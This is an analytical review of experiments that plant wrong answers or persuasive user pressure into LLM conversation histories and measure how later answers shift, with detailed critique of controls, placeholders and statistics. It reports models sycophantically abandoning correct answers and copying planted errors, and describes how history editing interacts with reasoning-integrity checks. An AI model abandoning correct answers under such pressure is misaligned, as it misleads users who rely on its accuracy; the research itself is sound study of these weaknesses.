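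In this experiment, the label pushed the model away from the answer it had just given. That fits the idea that models give extra weight to whatever they are told is their own, but the model could also have had a legitimate reason for doubt. The note implies that it had once reasoned its way to a different answer, and doesn't mention that the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong option.

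## How strongly does a planted wrong answer pull later answers?

In the even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma kept about a quarter of the wrong answers planted in its name. Nam and colleagues ran a larger test, with ten models and up to ten planted wrong answers in a row. On spatial-reasoning problems, two planted answers cut the average accuracy of three commercial models from 65 to 45 percent. GPT-4.1 lost 29 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.

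They call the effect *pigeonholing*, because the history confines a model to a narrow set of answers.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Each conversation opens with a question and an assistant message giving a wrong answer. The user then repeats the question word for word, without objecting to the answer. To plant more than one mistake, the researchers repeat the exchange with the same wrong answer each time.

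The type of mistake depends on the task:

- On spatial and coding problems, the researchers sample the model several times and plant its most common mistake.
- If the model always solves a spatial problem, it has no mistake to plant, so they use a random integer between 0 and 100.
- On multiple-choice questions, they plant a random wrong option.

Planting a model's most common mistake is the most realistic choice, because users are most likely to see that error. But it makes it harder to measure how often the model adopts the planted answer. If a model's fresh answers are correct 60 percent of the time, contain its most common mistake 30 percent of the time and contain other mistakes 10 percent of the time, three-quarters of its fresh errors already match the planted one.

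Planting a random wrong option avoids this problem. On four-option questions, the chance level stays at one in three even if the model strongly prefers one wrong option, because the researcher's choice doesn't depend on the model's. The drawback is that many planted answers will be ones the model would almost never give.

Ni had another participant suggest a tempting wrong option, the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. This method works even when the model never makes a mistake, so it would have removed the need for random options and, on multiple-choice questions, random integers.

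Nam and colleagues did not plant different types of mistake on the same questions, so their results don't show how much plausibility matters.

### Spatial reasoning and coding

The spatial test has 43 problems about the intersections and orientations of shapes. Each model answered every problem 50 times per condition, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Fresh accuracy | After two planted answers | Drop in points | Relative drop |
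|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 29.0 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 5.3 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 26.8 | 41% |
| Mean | 65.0% | 44.7% | 20.4 | 37% |

The paper's headline figure for this test, a 37 percent drop, is the mean of the three relative drops.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an easier test. It was right 85 percent of the time at a low temperature, so it probably solved many problems on all 50 attempts, and for those problems the researchers planted random integers. They more often gave GPT-4.1 its own most common wrong answer. The gap between the two models therefore depends on how plausible the planted answers were as well as how well each model resisted them. Claude's drop also amounts to only about two of the 43 problems, so it might not appear with a different set.

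For the coding test, the researchers gave each model 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt. Each model tried every problem three times in each condition. Five planted copies of a wrong solution lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percent.

The fresh and planted conditions use the same problems, so this selection doesn't by itself create the drop. But the models had already failed these problems, so their accuracy starts low, and a relative drop can make a small change look large. If a model solved 20 percent of them on a fresh retry, a 36 percent drop would take it to about 13 percent. Any correct answer to these problems is also easily disrupted, so we can infer little from the result about coding problems that a model usually solves.

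Models also follow planted solutions that are meant to be correct. The researchers took five coding problems, rewrote a working solution to each with a different approach, and planted the rewrite five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the planted approach in 213 of 250 attempts, and in none when asked fresh. GPT-4.1 used it in 51, 50 of them on a single problem. The paper reports an average adoption rate of 20 percent across the three models, but its counts show that 20 is the average number of matches per 50 attempts, so the rate is about 41 percent.

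### One mistake or five

The researchers tested three small open models with varying numbers of planted mistakes on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and social reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Fresh | 1 mistake | 2 mistakes | 3 mistakes | 5 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 44.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
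| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 52.3% | 49.3% |

Nam and colleagues report relative drops of 10 to 42 percent after one mistake and 24 to 62 percent after five. In percentage points, the drops were 6 to 17 after one mistake and 16 to 25 after five.

The first mistake accounted for the largest share of the loss, 40 to 67 percent of the total after five mistakes. Each of the next four added another 2 to 3 points to the loss on average, a similar amount in all three models. The models differed mainly in how much they lost after the first mistake.

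MotiveBench contributes a lot to Gemma's large initial drop. The benchmark asks three questions about each scenario and counts the scenario as wrong if any answer is wrong, which magnifies any effect on the separate answers. Gemma's score on it fell from 38 percent to 0.3 percent after a single mistake. Without MotiveBench, Gemma's relative drop after one mistake is 31 percent instead of 41 percent.

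The effect also varied widely between benchmarks. After five mistakes, Qwen3 4B lost 2 points on ARC, a set of school science questions where it started at 97 percent. It lost 26 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where it started at 41 percent. Difficulty can't be the only reason, because it lost just 2 points on MMLU-Pro, where it started at 66 percent.

More history does not always mean a larger effect. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, of which 90 percent were "yes" or 90 percent were "no". The average shift was about 5 percentage points, and it was the same after 5 turns as after 50. (Temkit describes the shift as toward the earlier verdicts, but under the paper's own formula its negative sign would mean away from them.)

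The two results are compatible. Temkit tested no history shorter than five turns, so the effect could have grown before that point. The earlier judgments in that study were also about other items, so they could suggest a general tendency to say yes or no, but not an answer to the current question.

### Repeating the planted answer

A drop in accuracy could come from confusion rather than from the planted answer itself. To check, the researchers looked at seven open models on GPQA Diamond and calculated how many of their wrong answers matched the planted one. They also measured how varied the answers were, using entropy:

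H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of a model's 50 answers that chose option i. Entropy is 0 if all 50 answers agree and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four options.

| Planted turns | Wrong answers that repeat the planted one: mean (range) | Entropy in bits: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% expected by chance | 0.89 (0.58–1.30) |
| 2 | 65% (45–87%) | 0.47 (0.09–1.00) |
| 5 | 82% (65–94%) | 0.22 (0.02–0.68) |
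| 10 | 89% (75–99%) | 0.10 (0–0.48) |

Even after two planted turns, every model's wrong answers matched the planted option more often than chance would predict. Confusion alone would have spread the errors over all three wrong options, so this pattern is the study's best evidence that the content of the planted answer matters, and not just the longer conversation. The paper says that more than 75 percent of errors matched the planted option, but this holds for all seven models only after ten planted turns.

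An entropy of 0.89 bits corresponds to a 69-to-31 split between two options, and 0.10 bits to a 99-to-1 split. So after ten planted turns, the models gave the same answer nearly every time. Low entropy shows only that a model repeats its answer, although Nam and colleagues describe the models as more confident. Ten planted *correct* answers also brought the average down to 0.10 bits, so entropy fell about as much whether the planted answers were right or wrong.

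The paper gives the temperature for the entropy test as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another. The fall in entropy within each model is still informative, but the absolute values are hard to compare with those of other studies.

### Changing sides on controversial claims

The three commercial models also gave yes-or-no opinions on 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their employees. The researchers asked each model about each claim 50 times to find its usual answer, then planted the opposite answer twice. A flip is any answer that goes against the usual one.

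| Model | Fresh | After two planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Mean | 3.2% | 27.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest drop on the spatial problems but flipped the most on the opinion questions, so resistance on one task doesn't carry over to another. Opinion questions have no correct answer that a model can recover by working through the problem again, as it can with a spatial problem.

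The near-zero flip rate in the fresh condition may make the opinions look firmer than they are, because almost evenly balanced opinions can also produce it at a low temperature. A model that would answer yes 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 answers yes 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. If the planted answer lowers the log-odds of yes at a temperature of 1 by 1, the shift used in the earlier examples, the model answers yes less than 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

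When the user instead claimed to "strongly believe" the opposite view, 18 percent of answers flipped. Nam and colleagues suggest that models can be even more sycophantic toward their supposed earlier replies than toward the user. But the planted view appeared twice and the user's only once, so the comparison isn't equal.

### Does fresh accuracy predict susceptibility?

Nam and colleagues expected planted answers to mislead models more on harder problems. To test this, they correlated a model's fresh accuracy on each problem with its accuracy after planted answers. They concluded that doing well on a problem when asked fresh offers a model little protection.

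They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two conditions rank the problems in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With two planted turns, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the seven open models, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 with two planted turns and from −0.01 to 0.41 with ten. Claude's and Gemini's figures are not low, so the conclusion fits GPT-4.1 and the open models better.

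The correlation also measures how well the problems keep their original order of difficulty, whereas the researchers asked whether easy and hard problems are equally vulnerable to planted answers. Suppose a model solves four problems 100, 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time. If planted answers halve each rate, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1. If they bring every rate close to zero, leaving only chance differences, the correlation will be near 0. In both cases, each problem loses about the same share of its original rate, so a low correlation doesn't show that easy and hard problems are equally vulnerable.

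On the spatial problems, difficulty also determined the type of planted mistake. Problems the model always solved got a random integer as the planted answer, and the others got the model's most common mistake. Even a direct comparison of the losses on easy and hard problems would therefore mix the effect of difficulty with that of the planted answer's plausibility.

Studies that group questions by the model's own uncertainty find a larger effect when the model is less certain. Temkit reports a standardized effect of 0.36 for items on which a model's fresh verdicts varied and 0.15 for items on which they were unanimous. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern under user pushback. Neither comparison used planted wrong answers to the question being asked, but both suggest that the stability of a model's fresh answer matters. The planted-answer experiment could test this by using the same type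 of mistake throughout and comparing the change in log-odds at different levels of fresh accuracy.

Nam and colleagues are still right that high fresh accuracy doesn't make a model safe from a planted wrong answer. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.13, so many problems it usually solved must have dropped far down the ranking.

### Bare numbers and repeated exchanges

In the spatial test, the user asks the model to "think critically", but the planted reply is a bold number with no working. After two such replies, a model may imitate their format and skip the reasoning it needs. Its accuracy would then fall even if the planted number had no influence.

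This explanation can't account for everything, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason in hidden text before it replied and still lost 27 points. But for these problems the paper reports only accuracy, not how often the models repeated the planted number. Planting a bare correct number or a bare placeholder would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

A missing explanation can also make a planted answer *less* persuasive. Huang and Zhang planted moral verdicts in three forms: alone, with a rationale the same model had written, and with a rationale twice as long. They then asked again without pushback and compared how often the model switched with the rate expected from their memoryless redraw, in which the first answer has no influence. For verdicts a model rarely gave on its own, it switched 53 percent as often as expected after a bare verdict, 37 to 40 percent as often after a verdict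 with a rationale, and 42 percent as often after its original text. Where the expected rate was 80 percent, the model switched about 42 percent of the time after a bare verdict and about 30 to 32 percent after one with a rationale.

In that experiment, the model stuck to a planted rationale about as firmly as to its own original text, and less firmly to a bare verdict. Nam and colleagues planted bare answers, so their results may understate how strongly a real mistake affects later answers on opinion questions. On mathematics, their results may overstate the effect because the planted answers leave out the working.

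Another problem is that few real conversations repeat a question the way the experiment does. Its user asks the same question up to eleven times and receives the same wrong answer up to ten times without ever commenting on it. The paper opens with a user who keeps pasting the same error message into a chat until the model's bad fix becomes unbearable, but that user is telling the model that its code fails.

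A model may treat such a history as a pattern to complete rather than as a record of its views. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, and five identical question-and-answer pairs form a very clear pattern. Continuing it would still count as consistency pressure under the definition used here, because the earlier answers cause the change. But the five-mistake and ten-mistake results are then a poor guide to ordinary use. The one-mistake results are closer to what a user might encounter, and they show losses of 6 to 17 points in the small models.

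### Planted answers and own errors

Planting wrong answers gives researchers far more cases to study than relying on a model's own errors. Qwen3 4B gets 97 percent of the 3,548 ARC questions right, which leaves about 107 errors, nearly all on questions that are hard for it. A researcher can plant a wrong answer for all 3,548. Researchers can also vary the number of planted mistakes, and use the same method in dialogues about videos or with wrong drafts in reasoning tasks.

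The main scientific advantage is that planting separates a model that can't correct an error from one that doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average was 64.5 percent, so the models were much worse at correcting errors in their own replies than identical errors in the user's message. In Tsui's test, the models continued the reply that contained the error instead of answering in a new turn, so the figure doesn't measure the pull of an earlier turn.

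Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or had it and failed to use it. A study that used only models' own errors would contain many such ambiguous cases.

A model's own errors can still reveal consistency pressure if the researcher also asks the question again without showing them to the model. Ni did this with Qwen3.5-27B on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. On the questions it first got wrong, a fresh rerun gave the correct answer 21.4 percent of the time. When the model saw its own wrong reasoning and answer and had to decide whether to keep them, it gave the correct answer only 8.5 percent of the time. The request to keep or change the answer appeared only in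 the second condition, so it may explain part of the gap.

Nam and colleagues also let their small models answer repeatedly with their own earlier attempts in view. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 43 percent on the first attempt to 51 on the second and 54 on the third. No model's score ever fell, which suggests that a question counts as solved if any attempt was right. If so, the second attempt fixed about 13 percent of the errors from the first. There were no fresh second attempts for comparison, so we can't tell whether seeing the first answer helped or hurt. Training on conversations with planted mistakes raised accuracy after such mistakes by 43 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning, but it didn't reliably help models correct their own errors.

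Planting wrong answers doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, because the losses above apply only to conversations where the earlier answer is wrong. Without planting, Qwen3 4B's first answer on ARC would be right 97 percent of the time, and the same pull would then help it stay right. To estimate the net effect on users, a researcher needs the model's own answers, right and wrong, at the rates they normally occur.

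A model may also react differently to text it did not write, but G. and Lindsey found a gap in certainty that was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. The accuracy comparison between one and five mistakes used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, where the origin of the text may matter least. Larger models could respond differently, in either direction.

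*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which some assistant turns came from another source. Some models could identify these turns when asked, but when simply continuing the conversation, models almost never mentioned the replacement. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so without being asked. A model could still give a planted answer less weight without mentioning it, so the lack of comment doesn't prove that the model mistook the answer for its own.

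### Planting answers in current models

Researchers can plant answers in the conversation history of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows developers how to write a past conversation by hand, using GPT-5.5 as its example. OpenAI presumes that messages with the assistant role came from the model.

Hidden reasoning makes the experiment harder. Newer models often reason before they reply, and the interface returns this reasoning encrypted for the developer to send back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that ties each block of reasoning to everything before it in the conversation. If a researcher changes an earlier answer, the request fails unless they let the service drop the affected blocks. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies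 only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

A conversation that the researcher writes from scratch contains no such blocks, so Nam and colleagues' design would still work. The check affects researchers who record a real conversation and then replace one of its answers. If they drop the later reasoning from the edited version, they must also drop it from the unedited one, or the two histories will differ in more than the answer.

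Comparing planted answers with a model's own errors is even harder. When Huang and Zhang replayed GPT-6 Astra's answers, they attached the encrypted reasoning that had produced each one. Researchers can't write encrypted reasoning for a planted answer, so in models with encrypted reasoning, the model's own error can come with reasoning that a planted answer lacks.

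## Which part of the history causes the change: the answer, the wording or the extra turns?

Dutta and colleagues persuaded a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to abandon its correct answers to 300 factual questions, then asked the questions again. It answered 24 correctly with the earlier conversation still in its context and 267 correctly in a new conversation. The earlier conversation contained the model's false answer, its original correct answer, the user's arguments for the false one and several extra turns. The final request was also worded differently. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so researchers have started to change them one at a time.

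### Branching from a saved conversation

Dutta and colleagues begin with a question that the model answers correctly. A scripted user then contradicts the answer, confidently states a false one, insists on it and finally cites an authority. The script stops as soon as the model adopts the false answer, and the researchers save the conversation. Every later test starts from its own copy of the saved conversation, so the model's reply in one test can't affect the next. In one case, Llama correctly named Sarajevo as the site of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination, then gave in to a user who said Belgrade. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it, although it answered Sarajevo in a new conversation.

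In the main experiment, the new conversation restated the question and added "Answer independently from your own knowledge." The last message in the saved conversation told the model to set aside the user's claims and answer the original question again, but did not restate the question. The two conversations therefore differed in the final request as well as the history.

The researchers fixed this in a follow-up with 46 of Llama's false answers, collected in a separate run. The last message was always the question and the sentence "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." Only the history before it varied:

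| History before the last message | Correct | Repeated the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole saved conversation | 16 of 46 | 17 of 46 |
| The question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 of 46 | 1 of 46 |
| The question and "I have noted the question." | 42 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| None | 41 of 46 | 0 of 46 |

The difference between 16 and 42 remained significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.0000002). Different wording therefore can't explain most of Llama's gap. Repeating the question or having an earlier exchange can't explain it either, because the neutral exchange did no harm.

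In the second row, Llama did worse than with no history, even though consistency pressure should help a model whose history contains its own correct answer. The last message may explain this, since it tells the model to disregard prior claims, and the correct answer is one of them. Only one of the 14 failures repeated the false answer, which fits this explanation. The difference from the fresh condition was not significant after correction (p = 0.11), so it may also be due to chance. The result still illustrates a limit of holding the wording constant, because the same instruction can mean different things after different histories.

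The other two models in the follow-up showed no significant effect. Qwen 3.5 4B got 27 of 31 questions right with the full history and 30 with the neutral one. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters got 30 of 34 right with the full history and 33 with the neutral one. These results are weak evidence that the history had no effect, because each model made only four errors with the full history. Even if a model had corrected all four with the neutral history and made no new errors, the exact McNemar p-value would have been 0.125.

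On Llama, the full-history condition produced 16 correct answers, compared with 7 in an earlier run. The fresh condition produced 41, compared with 42 in the earlier run. A first rerun had accidentally changed the order of the fields in the output format, but the researchers still got a different result after restoring the original order. They couldn't trace the cause because they hadn't saved the exact requests from the earlier run. A researcher who compares one condition from an old run with the other from a new run could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of history.

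### The user's claims and the model's false answer

The gap between 16 and 42 doesn't measure consistency pressure alone, because a user's pressure produced these errors. The full history contains up to four messages arguing for the false answer, which the neutral history leaves out.

Two edits in the earlier run help to separate these causes. In one, the researchers replaced the user's last push with neutral text but kept the false answer that followed it. Llama got 9 of 46 questions right, about the same as the 7 it got right with the full history. In the other, they deleted both the push and the false answer, and Llama got 20 right. Most of the improvement came when the false answer was also removed. Across all five models in that run, 68 of 126 answers were correct with the full history, 78 with neutral text in place of the push, and 96 with both messages deleted. This is the closest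 the study comes to measuring consistency pressure, although deleting both messages also shortened the conversation by one exchange.

Another experiment suggests that the change comes from the user's false claims rather than the assistant's. The researchers took 167 saved conversations from Llama and Qwen and rewrote the user's false claims as quotations labeled as unverified. The models then gave the false answer 13 times, down from 70 when the user asserted the claims. When the researchers rewrote the assistant's false answer in the same way, the pooled effect was small enough to rule out a difference of 10 points in either direction.

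The two results can both be right, because a quotation in the assistant's turn still contains the false answer, while deleting the turn removes it. The presence of the false answer in that turn may matter more than whether the assistant endorses it. The labels also mark the claim as unverified, which may explain as much of the drop from 70 to 13 as the loss of an insistent user does.

### How the last message changes the result

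Starting a new conversation did not help six larger models that the researchers used through commercial services. These models adopted a false answer only 87 times. When asked again, they answered correctly in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and 75 in a new one. The two requests were worded differently, as in the main experiment, and 79 correct answers left little room for improvement. When the question was paraphrased and asked after five neutral exchanges, the number of correct answers fell to 57, so changing the wording and adding a delay reduced accuracy more than keeping the history did.

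Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy when there is no history. On 115 questions that models had previously answered correctly, repeating the original request produced 108 correct answers, while paraphrasing it produced 101.

Removing the history can also change the form of the answer. One of the DeepSeek models got 62 of 62 questions right in the saved conversation and 54 right in a new one. In three of the eight failures, the model gave the correct answer in a full sentence, but the automatic grader accepted only a name. Only the saved conversation contained short answers that the model could imitate. With a strict grader, researchers could therefore mistake an improvement in formatting for an improvement in knowledge.

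Adding one sentence to the end of a conversation can affect accuracy as much as editing the history. *The Cost of Conversation* tested six models that answer questions about videos. In one set of experiments, the researchers ended conversations by asking for the model's best answer based on everything it had been told. This request raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points with the history unchanged. The unedited conversations and most of the edited ones included it, so it can't account for the effects of those edits.

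When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with a bracketed note, they also added a system message that explained the note and told the model to focus on the user's latest message. The condition with full replies had no such message, so some of the difference between the two conditions could come from the instruction to focus.

Telling a model to ignore the history is much less effective than removing it. Shnaidman tried various ways to restore a model's original behavior after a user had argued for a wrong option, testing them on 14 combinations of seven open models and two benchmarks. A method succeeded if it brought the average probability of the wrong option to within 2.5 points of its value in a clean conversation, kept accuracy within 1 point, and met three further limits. Methods that kept the history, such as a retraction by the user or a system message, succeeded in 2 or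 3 combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary succeeded in 11, and deleting the pressure succeeded in all 14.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because deleting the pressure turns leaves the model with almost the same input as the clean conversation. A more informative test removed those turns gradually. In five combinations with large effects, the model improved as more turns were removed but returned to its original behavior only when all of them were gone. Shnaidman also reports controls showing that neither the length of the dialogue nor the mere mention of the false answer explained the effect. But the deleted turns contained the model's replies as well as the user's claims, so the experiment can't separate consistency pressure from the user's influence.

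### Deleting and masking replies

*The Cost of Conversation* tests models with a user who doesn't try to persuade them. The user typically asks "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and gives two to seven true clues, such as that the object collides with something blue. The model sees 24 frames of the video throughout. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was 51 percent when all the clues came in one paragraph, 50 percent when they came as a list, and 39 percent when the user gave one clue per turn and the model replied after each.

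After the first of seven clues, the models already guessed a specific answer 87 percent of the time, usually when several candidates still fitted. The later turns therefore contain the models' own errors, but the models made them on an incomplete question. This differs from asking the same question twice.

The researchers then took 3,218 recorded conversations for each of six models, edited the earlier replies and had the model answer the last message again. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

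| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replies replaced with "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Correct answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
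| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Deleting the replies improved every model's score by 2.4 to 12.1 points. But models number each token by its position in the sequence, so deleting a reply also lowers every later token's number and moves it closer to the video frames.

To check whether this shift in position caused the gain, the researchers masked the replies in the five open models, removing the reply tokens before the first layer and keeping the other tokens at their original positions. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points, within 2 points of the gain from deletion in the same software, so the change in position contributes little. The mask is also more thorough than blocking attention only from the last token, because it prevents information in the replies from reaching the final answer through the user's later messages.

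Length is also unlikely to explain the change. The replies together average only 39 to 83 tokens, about 1 percent of the input, which is mostly video frames.

### When "Noted." is not neutral

Replacing the replies with "Noted." should be a better control than deletion. It raised accuracy in four models and made no clear difference in LLaVA. In Kimi, accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent because the model answered "Noted." to 2,126 of the 3,218 final questions. A planted wrong answer lowered Kimi's accuracy slightly less than this.

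Kimi's own earlier replies help it by 13 points when the control is this placeholder, but hurt it by 6 points when the control is deletion.

Copying the placeholder "Noted." has nothing to do with the content of an earlier answer, so subtracting its effect would distort the estimate. Researchers can detect this copying by counting how often the final answer repeats the placeholder. "Noted." needs its own test, as does the "xx" that replaced hidden answers in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Using two or three differently worded placeholders would show whether a result depends on one of them.

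### Which words in the reply matter

The planted answers give the clearest evidence that content matters. Every earlier assistant turn names the same wrong candidate in the wrong-answer condition and the right one in the correct-answer condition. The two histories have the same number of turns and nearly the same length, but accuracy differed between them by 13 points in GPT-4.1 and by 47 to 85 points in the open models.

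LLaVA scored 90.5 percent when the assistant turns in its history contained correct answers, but only about 31 percent when it received all the clues at once. It was mostly repeating the answers in its history, so the high scores in this condition are not evidence of understanding.

The measured harm from a planted wrong answer depends on what it is compared with. The paper reports that it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.2 points relative to the model's own replies, but those replies already contain wrong guesses that lower accuracy. Relative to the reply "Noted.", which GPT-4.1 handled well, the planted answer lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

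Another edit replaced each of the model's own replies with "My answer:" followed by the answer it contained. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every model. This suggests that the answers cause the loss of accuracy and the surrounding text adds little to it. But the test is weak because there was little surrounding text to remove. The original replies in the open models averaged only about 8 to 17 tokens, including the markers for the assistant's turn.

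A smaller experiment with 150 questions used different kinds of planted replies. One contained general analysis, without describing the video or naming an answer. Another gave a false description of the video but included a statement that the model would wait before answering. A third only named a wrong answer.

| Model | "Noted." | Empty analysis | False description, no answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
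| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.0% | 41.3% | 50.7% | 19.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.0% | 38.7% | 26.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 44.0% |

The empty analysis had no significant effect, so extra assistant text is not harmful in itself. The wrong answer lowered accuracy in all three models, although the confidence interval for GPT-4.1 just includes zero. The false description is harder to interpret because it lowered InternVL's accuracy by 15 points, yet Qwen did better with it than with "Noted.", and GPT-4.1 probably did too. A false description is unlikely to help, but the promise to wait might, for example by encouraging the model to reconsider all the clues at the end. Testing a true description with the same promise would have separated the two effects.

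### Matching the length of the reply

In text-only conversations, replies make up much more of the input, so replacing them with one word shortens the history considerably. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) tested whether this matters. They gave five models tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems, and revealed the details of each task over several turns. They then replaced every earlier reply in the recorded conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

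On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations. For 264 of them, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until the replacement had as many words as the original reply. The short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. If the models had benefited from a shorter history, the long version should have helped less.

The researchers matched length only approximately, because they counted stretches of text between spaces, and the number of tokens in such a stretch varies a lot. A line of code, for example, can contain many tokens and few spaces. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the number of tokens exactly. The best estimate is that length made almost no difference, but 264 conversations are too few to be sure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from about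 −0.04 to 0.04, so length could still account for a little over half of the effect.

The average also combines opposite effects, since replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. An early draft of a program may contain work that the model can reuse. Experiments that repeat a complete question avoid this complication.

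Huang and colleagues took 96 replies by GPT-5.2 in which a language model acting as a judge had found something wrongly carried over from an earlier turn, such as a bug or an invented fact. They replaced all the earlier assistant messages with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The judge found no errors of these types in the new replies.

This shows that long text alone doesn't produce such errors, but the outcome was nearly certain in advance because a model can't carry over a bug from a message that is no longer there. The researchers also selected replies that the judge had flagged and didn't rerun them with the original history, so they don't know how many errors would have disappeared by chance. The filler wasn't neutral either, since GPT-5.2 apologized in one reply for the unrelated garbage in its earlier messages.

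### Adding turns without adding answers

Several of these experiments provide evidence on whether a longer conversation is itself a problem. With Llama 3.2 3B, one neutral exchange before the question made no difference. In *The Cost of Conversation*, the user spent six turns only saying things like wanting to gather their thoughts, then gave the whole request at once. Accuracy averaged 44.7 percent across the six models, compared with 46.3 percent for the same request without the earlier turns. Kimi lost 5 points and the other models lost 3 or less.

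Splitting the request over only two turns was worse, at 37.7 percent. Here the model replies after seeing half the clues, so its history contains a premature answer. The number of turns doesn't easily explain why six turns without an answer did less harm than one turn that invited a guess.

The researchers also pasted the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. If the alternation of turns caused the errors, this should have raised accuracy. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.5 points in four models and rose by 3 and 7 points in the other two. For most of the models, the replies therefore lowered accuracy about as much in a transcript as in the assistant's own turns. This counts somewhat against the view that models defend answers because they are their own, although a transcript still shows which lines came from the assistant.

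Some of the accuracy loss comes from the model having to collect clues from several messages, not just from the earlier replies. Repeating the full request in the last message, with all replies still in place, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11.7 points. For InternVL3.5-8B, this helped slightly more than deleting the replies. The gains from repetition and deletion overlap, so they can't be added to work out how much of the loss each cause explains.

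Extra turns can even help a model recover the correct answer if they come after the error. After mild disagreement from a user, Llama 3.2 3B recovered the correct answer in 24 of 47 cases when Dutta and colleagues asked immediately, and in 33 when they asked after five neutral exchanges. After other forms of pressure, the count rose only from 1 to 4 of 70. A study that puts filler between the planted answer and the final question may therefore measure less consistency pressure than one that asks immediately.

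### Editing one reply and replaying the rest

Replacing all the replies can't show which of them mattered, so Li and colleagues replaced one at a time with "Acknowledged", kept the user's recorded messages and had the model regenerate all its later replies. They did this for 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once.

In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score. Averaged over conversations, 31.5 percent of the edits helped, 57.6 percent changed nothing and 10.8 percent hurt. An edit's effect was almost uncorrelated (−0.005) with the edited reply's distance from the end of the conversation, so the most recent reply is not always the most influential.

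These figures overstate the effect of editing, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. On tasks scored as right or wrong, every selected conversation had ended in a wrong answer, so a new attempt could only match that result or improve on it. Each conversation also received about six edits. If a rerun without edits had a 10 percent chance of producing the correct answer, six reruns would produce it at least once in 47 percent of conversations.

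The right control is an *unedited replay*, which regenerates the same later replies from the same point but leaves the original reply in place. The researchers did this for 219 edits in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited version scored 0.085 higher on average than the replay (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). It scored higher in 57 cases, lower in 35 and the same in 127. So editing had a real effect, but much of the apparent benefit in any one conversation may be luck.

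The results from the 2,973 conversations lack this control, so they are open to the same objection. On tasks scored as right or wrong, replacing all the replies fixed 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A rerun with the original history would also have changed some outcomes in each direction, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero. When they repeated 60 of the single edits that had produced the largest effects, only 43 had the same outcome (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

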